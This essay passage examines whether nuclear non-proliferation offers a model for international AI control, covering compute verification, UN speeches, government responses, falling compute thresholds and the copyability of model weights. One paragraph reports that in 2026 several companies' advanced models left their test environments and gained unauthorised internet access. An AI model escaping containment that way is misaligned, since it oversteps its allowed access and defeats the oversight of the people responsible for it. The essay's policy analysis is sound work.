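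The paper describes six methods, which governments could combine:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- taps on the connections between chips;
- power meters and other sensors, combined with rerunning part of the declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence gathering.

The third method works much like a nuclear material balance. Inspectors use a data centre's power consumption to estimate how much computing it did, subtract what the operator declared, and investigate the difference. The method could have the same weakness at large sites. A centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their top speed performs about 10^25 operations, so an error of 1 per cent is 10^23, ten times the amount that would require approval under the draft treaty. Rerunning samples of the work and tapping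 the connections would help to reduce this error.

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers develop them much further. Governments could use the other three now, but their success depends on whether someone reveals a violation. Even perfect checks would show only whether a developer had kept to the limit, and someone would still have to decide whether the limit was safe.

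### What the company heads told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei called for "common global standards" for testing whether models might escape control or help people misuse them, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that the race between companies was "not a law of nature" and urged governments to agree on binding rules.

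Neither company head is quoted as asking for a new agency, though later coverage can give the opposite impression. In November, Regroup Playbook presented an IAEA-style authority as a proposal from OpenAI's leaders, but the words it quoted come from the 2023 post. It also says that Amodei backed a "global standards body" over the summer, but such a body need not have inspectors. The two men's requests in New York are closer to the system for civil aviation, the model the newsletter itself prefers. In that system, a UN agency sets common safety standards, national regulators enforce them, and pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment.

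### How governments have responded

The clearest official support for an international body came the day before the session. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, joined the European Commission in calling for compulsory testing before release. They asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). More than 30 countries had backed the declaration by November.

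That same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. A week later, his government and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

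Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In late September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks would set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement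 from the meeting mentions this. These steps resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 more than the NPT, since neither country has accepted limits or inspections.

The US government has gone furthest in denying technology to others, the part of the nuclear model that needs no treaty. It restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

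Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread was so hard to control. The UN is still trying to build support for international oversight. It set up the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked members to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next session of the Global Dialogue is due in May 2027.

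The countries that want a new body could start one without the great powers, just as the NPT operated without France and China until 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union supported the NPT from the start, and an AI agency without the United States and China would have no right to inspect most of the world's leading developers.

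## Where the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds

Plans to control AI on the nuclear model rest on a comparison that scholars have debated for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, one of the broadest recent critiques of the comparison, grants that both technologies are powerful, have good and bad uses, and can set off a race between great powers. But it argues that nuclear material is much easier to track than the ingredients of AI, that companies build AI whereas governments built the bomb, that AI has uses in almost every industry, and that no disaster has yet made the public fear it.

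Some of these differences would ruin an attempt to keep anyone from acquiring a known AI capability but would barely affect limits on the few largest training runs, which are much less demanding to enforce.

### Chips are easier to count than plutonium

Non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, constant spending and sometimes military confrontation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that it was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a real physical bottleneck. (Plutonium, the alternative, is a bottleneck too.)

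Advanced AI chips are also scarce, and they may be even easier to control than nuclear material. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, whereas 14 countries have significant enrichment plants. Chips are solid objects, so inspectors could count them as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor, without the measurement error that can hide several bombs' worth of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

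The advantage may not last. Export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, much as Pakistan learned to make centrifuge parts it had once bought abroad. A chip register would also have to cover far more owners, because thousands of ordinary businesses want AI chips and almost nobody needs separated plutonium. More importantly, the number of chips needed for any given result keeps falling.

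### The same capability gets cheaper every year

For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as an amount that might be enough for one weapon. The figure can stay fixed because the physics of the chain reaction largely determines how much material a bomb needs. AI has no comparable fixed amount of computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less.

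Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same capability takes:

operations = 10^26 ÷ g^t

The table compares the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite with a rate twice as fast. It also shows how many Nvidia H100 chips it would take to finish the training in 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, and what those chips would cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

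| | Operations needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million |
| After 3 years, threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | $33 million |
| After 3 years, sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | $4 million |
| After 6 years, threefold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 40 | $1.2 million |
| After 6 years, sixfold | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1 | $31,000 |

A government that set its limit at 10^26 operations to keep this capability from spreading would have to cut the limit by a factor of 27 within three years at the slower rate, and by a factor of 216 at the faster one. At the faster rate, the new limit would be far below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can already download. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rule.

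These are extrapolations, and efficiency may improve faster for some skills than for others. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the requirement would still fall to an eighth in three years.

If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen at the threefold yearly rate, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would have shrunk to about 930 grams after three years and 34 grams after six. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly imagines a world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium at lower and lower enrichment. Controls in that world would become more intrusive and less effective. Governments could at first watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

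### Limiting the largest training runs

Toner separates two aims that advocates of AI non-proliferation often treat as one. The first is to control the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time. The second is to deny people a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The cost of training the best model has kept rising, while the cost of matching any past model has fallen quickly.

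Whether chip export controls can work therefore depends on their aim. They cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could reduce the number of players able to build the clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, that train frontier models. Toner is open to controls with the latter aim, including chip features that might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

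For dangerous capabilities that will spread anyway, Toner recommends using the time before they do, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Once it's clear that a frontier model can help with a certain attack, governments have limited time before terrorists can use a similar model. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies fix their software. Delaying the publication of new models would lengthen the buffer, so she supports some delay, but she doesn't expect it to work forever.

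Toner is answering Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep such models from terrorists indefinitely. Their best reply is that preparation might take too long, since vaccines and new equipment can take years while a model may spread in months. Toner concedes that her approach could fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together, and that it does not address the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Still, she has the stronger case on misuse, because permanent denial needs a limit that falls every year and an inspectorate that grows to match.

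A cap on the largest training runs would also weaken over time. If governments froze it at 10^26 operations and training became three times more efficient each year, then after three years a developer could stay within the cap and produce a model that once needed 2.7 × 10^27. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. The NPT's drafters did not face the problem of research making bombs easier to build every year.

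### A bomb cannot be copied

A state that gives away a bomb has one fewer, and the recipient needs scarce fissile material to build another. Bomb designs can be copied, and the IAEA never established how many copies of the Khan network's files had been made, but anyone who has a design still needs fissile material to build a weapon.

Model weights are closer to a finished product than centrifuges are. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, which summarizes the *Foreign Affairs* essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. A buyer of smuggled centrifuges still has years of work ahead, while someone who downloads weights needs only chips to run them. Chips are an obstacle for the largest models, but a diminishing one. Toner estimates that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop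 only a couple of years later.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes from this that the safeguards model is no longer enough to keep AI from helping terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. When an AI model runs on someone's own computer, no company can watch for misuse, enforce its safety rules or check what the user wants it for.

Defenders of control can reply that governments can regulate the decision to publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers could publish the weights of more capable models after showing that this was safe, and would restrict access when there was a credible threat of misuse. Such a rule could work for models that are still private, but a mistaken decision to publish would be permanent. The IAEA could use plant records to check South Africa's account of its bomb material, but no similar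 check could show that every copy of a published model was gone.

Theft is another weakness, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can stop a superpower's spies. A rival that stole a trained model would have it without carrying out the training run that inspectors were watching for.

### Large data centres are visible, small ones are not

Iraq's secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya aroused suspicion because its electricity supply was too large for the factory Iraq said it was. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 29,000 chips in the example would need about 20 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Three years later, the same capability would need about 0.75 megawatts at the threefold rate. At the sixfold rate it would need less than 0.1 megawatts, which many ordinary buildings could supply.

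The largest AI projects may be easier to find than secret nuclear plants, because burying a giant data centre, as Iran buried its enrichment plant at Fordow, would be extremely slow and expensive. Inspection is difficult because a forbidden model can be trained in the same building, and on the same chips, used to serve ordinary customers. Inspectors can detect uranium enriched to 90 per cent by swabbing for particles, but the only traces of a finished calculation are any records kept by the operator or stored on the chips.

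*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, beginning with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from outside, and left underground tests legal. The compromise was useful, but it let both countries keep developing weapons for decades. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders could see might have a similar result.

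### Nearly everyone wants AI

By Kaplow's count, only 16 states other than the five nuclear-weapon states have had an active nuclear weapons programme since 1968, so most members of the NPT gave up something they did not want. AI, by contrast, is a general-purpose technology with uses in medicine, business and government as well as war. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison overemphasises weapons and raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that earlier information technologies are a better guide to how governments might handle human-level AI.

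This objection is very strong against any plan to deny countries AI in general, but the main proposals wouldn't do that. Miotti's proposal and the draft treaty would prohibit superintelligence and leave ordinary AI alone. Few governments want a system that nobody can control. But they may not agree on where useful AI ends and dangerous AI begins, and the most profitable models are likely to be close to that line. The NPT has a similar problem with enrichment, which is legal for members but also takes them most of the way to a bomb.

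High demand can even help suppliers impose rules on buyers. Canada made South Korea ratify the NPT before selling it a reactor, and whoever controls the supply of chips could set similar conditions. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to let only states with adequate AI rules of their own have powerful chips.

Countries could also use advanced models over the internet without holding the weights, as many countries run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium. This would meet much of the demand and keep the number of developers small. But buyers would need to trust their supplier, and the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 gave them a reason for doubt. Governments that fear another interruption will want their own models, just as some governments say they want enrichment plants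 to secure their fuel supply.

### Companies build AI, and states can regulate companies

Industry leads the development of AI, whereas governments controlled the most dangerous nuclear technology when they laid the foundations of today's nuclear rules in the 1950s. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* lists this difference as a popular argument against the comparison. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI companies have strong commercial incentives and move faster than governments can write rules.

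War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts how nuclear weapons and AI are controlled. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, but voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse unlawful orders. The head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model and answers mainly to investors. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. The article acknowledges some restraint, such as Anthropic's limited early release of Claude Mythos 5 so that trusted users could repair software weaknesses first.

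These are good reasons to regulate AI companies, but they don't show that international control is impossible. A company is much easier to coerce than a sovereign state. Washington tried for years to stop Pakistan's bomb and failed, whereas its order to Anthropic took effect at once. Companies were also involved in nuclear proliferation. A French firm signed a contract to build South Korea a reprocessing plant before American pressure stopped the project, and factories in several countries made centrifuge parts for the Khan network. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with such firms through national export laws, and an AI agreement would probably have to work the same way.

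Governments must also be willing to restrain companies they regard as national champions. France was slow to accept limits on its nuclear exporters in the 1970s, and the AI industry matters much more to the American economy than reprocessing plants did to France's. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance is also a practical first step, because a government that cannot inspect its own developers can give foreign inspectors little help.

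### Who is afraid of what

AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, this alarmed Washington, but incidents so remote from most people's lives are unlikely to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight.

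But fear of nuclear weapons did not lead to international control of them in the year after Hiroshima. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could veto its punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected the terms. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They find that radical schemes of control can win broad support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). A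 government can praise international control in public while insisting on terms that its rival is sure to refuse.

The United States and China face a similar problem with AI, which Kluth describes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be safer if they slowed down, but each keeps racing because it assumes the other might cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks this is how the Cold War powers reached stability through deterrence. He doubts that AI will stay stable long enough for the same to happen. Even if it did, repetition helps only if each side can see what the other did last time, which depends on the inspections that neither country has accepted.

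The superpowers cooperated on the NPT after China's 1964 nuclear test gave them a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By then each had thousands of warheads, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals. The closest parallel today would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* contains essays by American and Chinese experts, from a dialogue begun in 2019, on whether their governments could coordinate on this. A treaty to halt superintelligence would be more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT, because it would require both powers to give up something that each hopes to get first.

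The United States and China would probably agree most easily to keep dangerous AI capabilities from third parties, but those capabilities get cheaper every year and can leak as a computer file. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check, at least for a few years, but it would restrict the two governments themselves.
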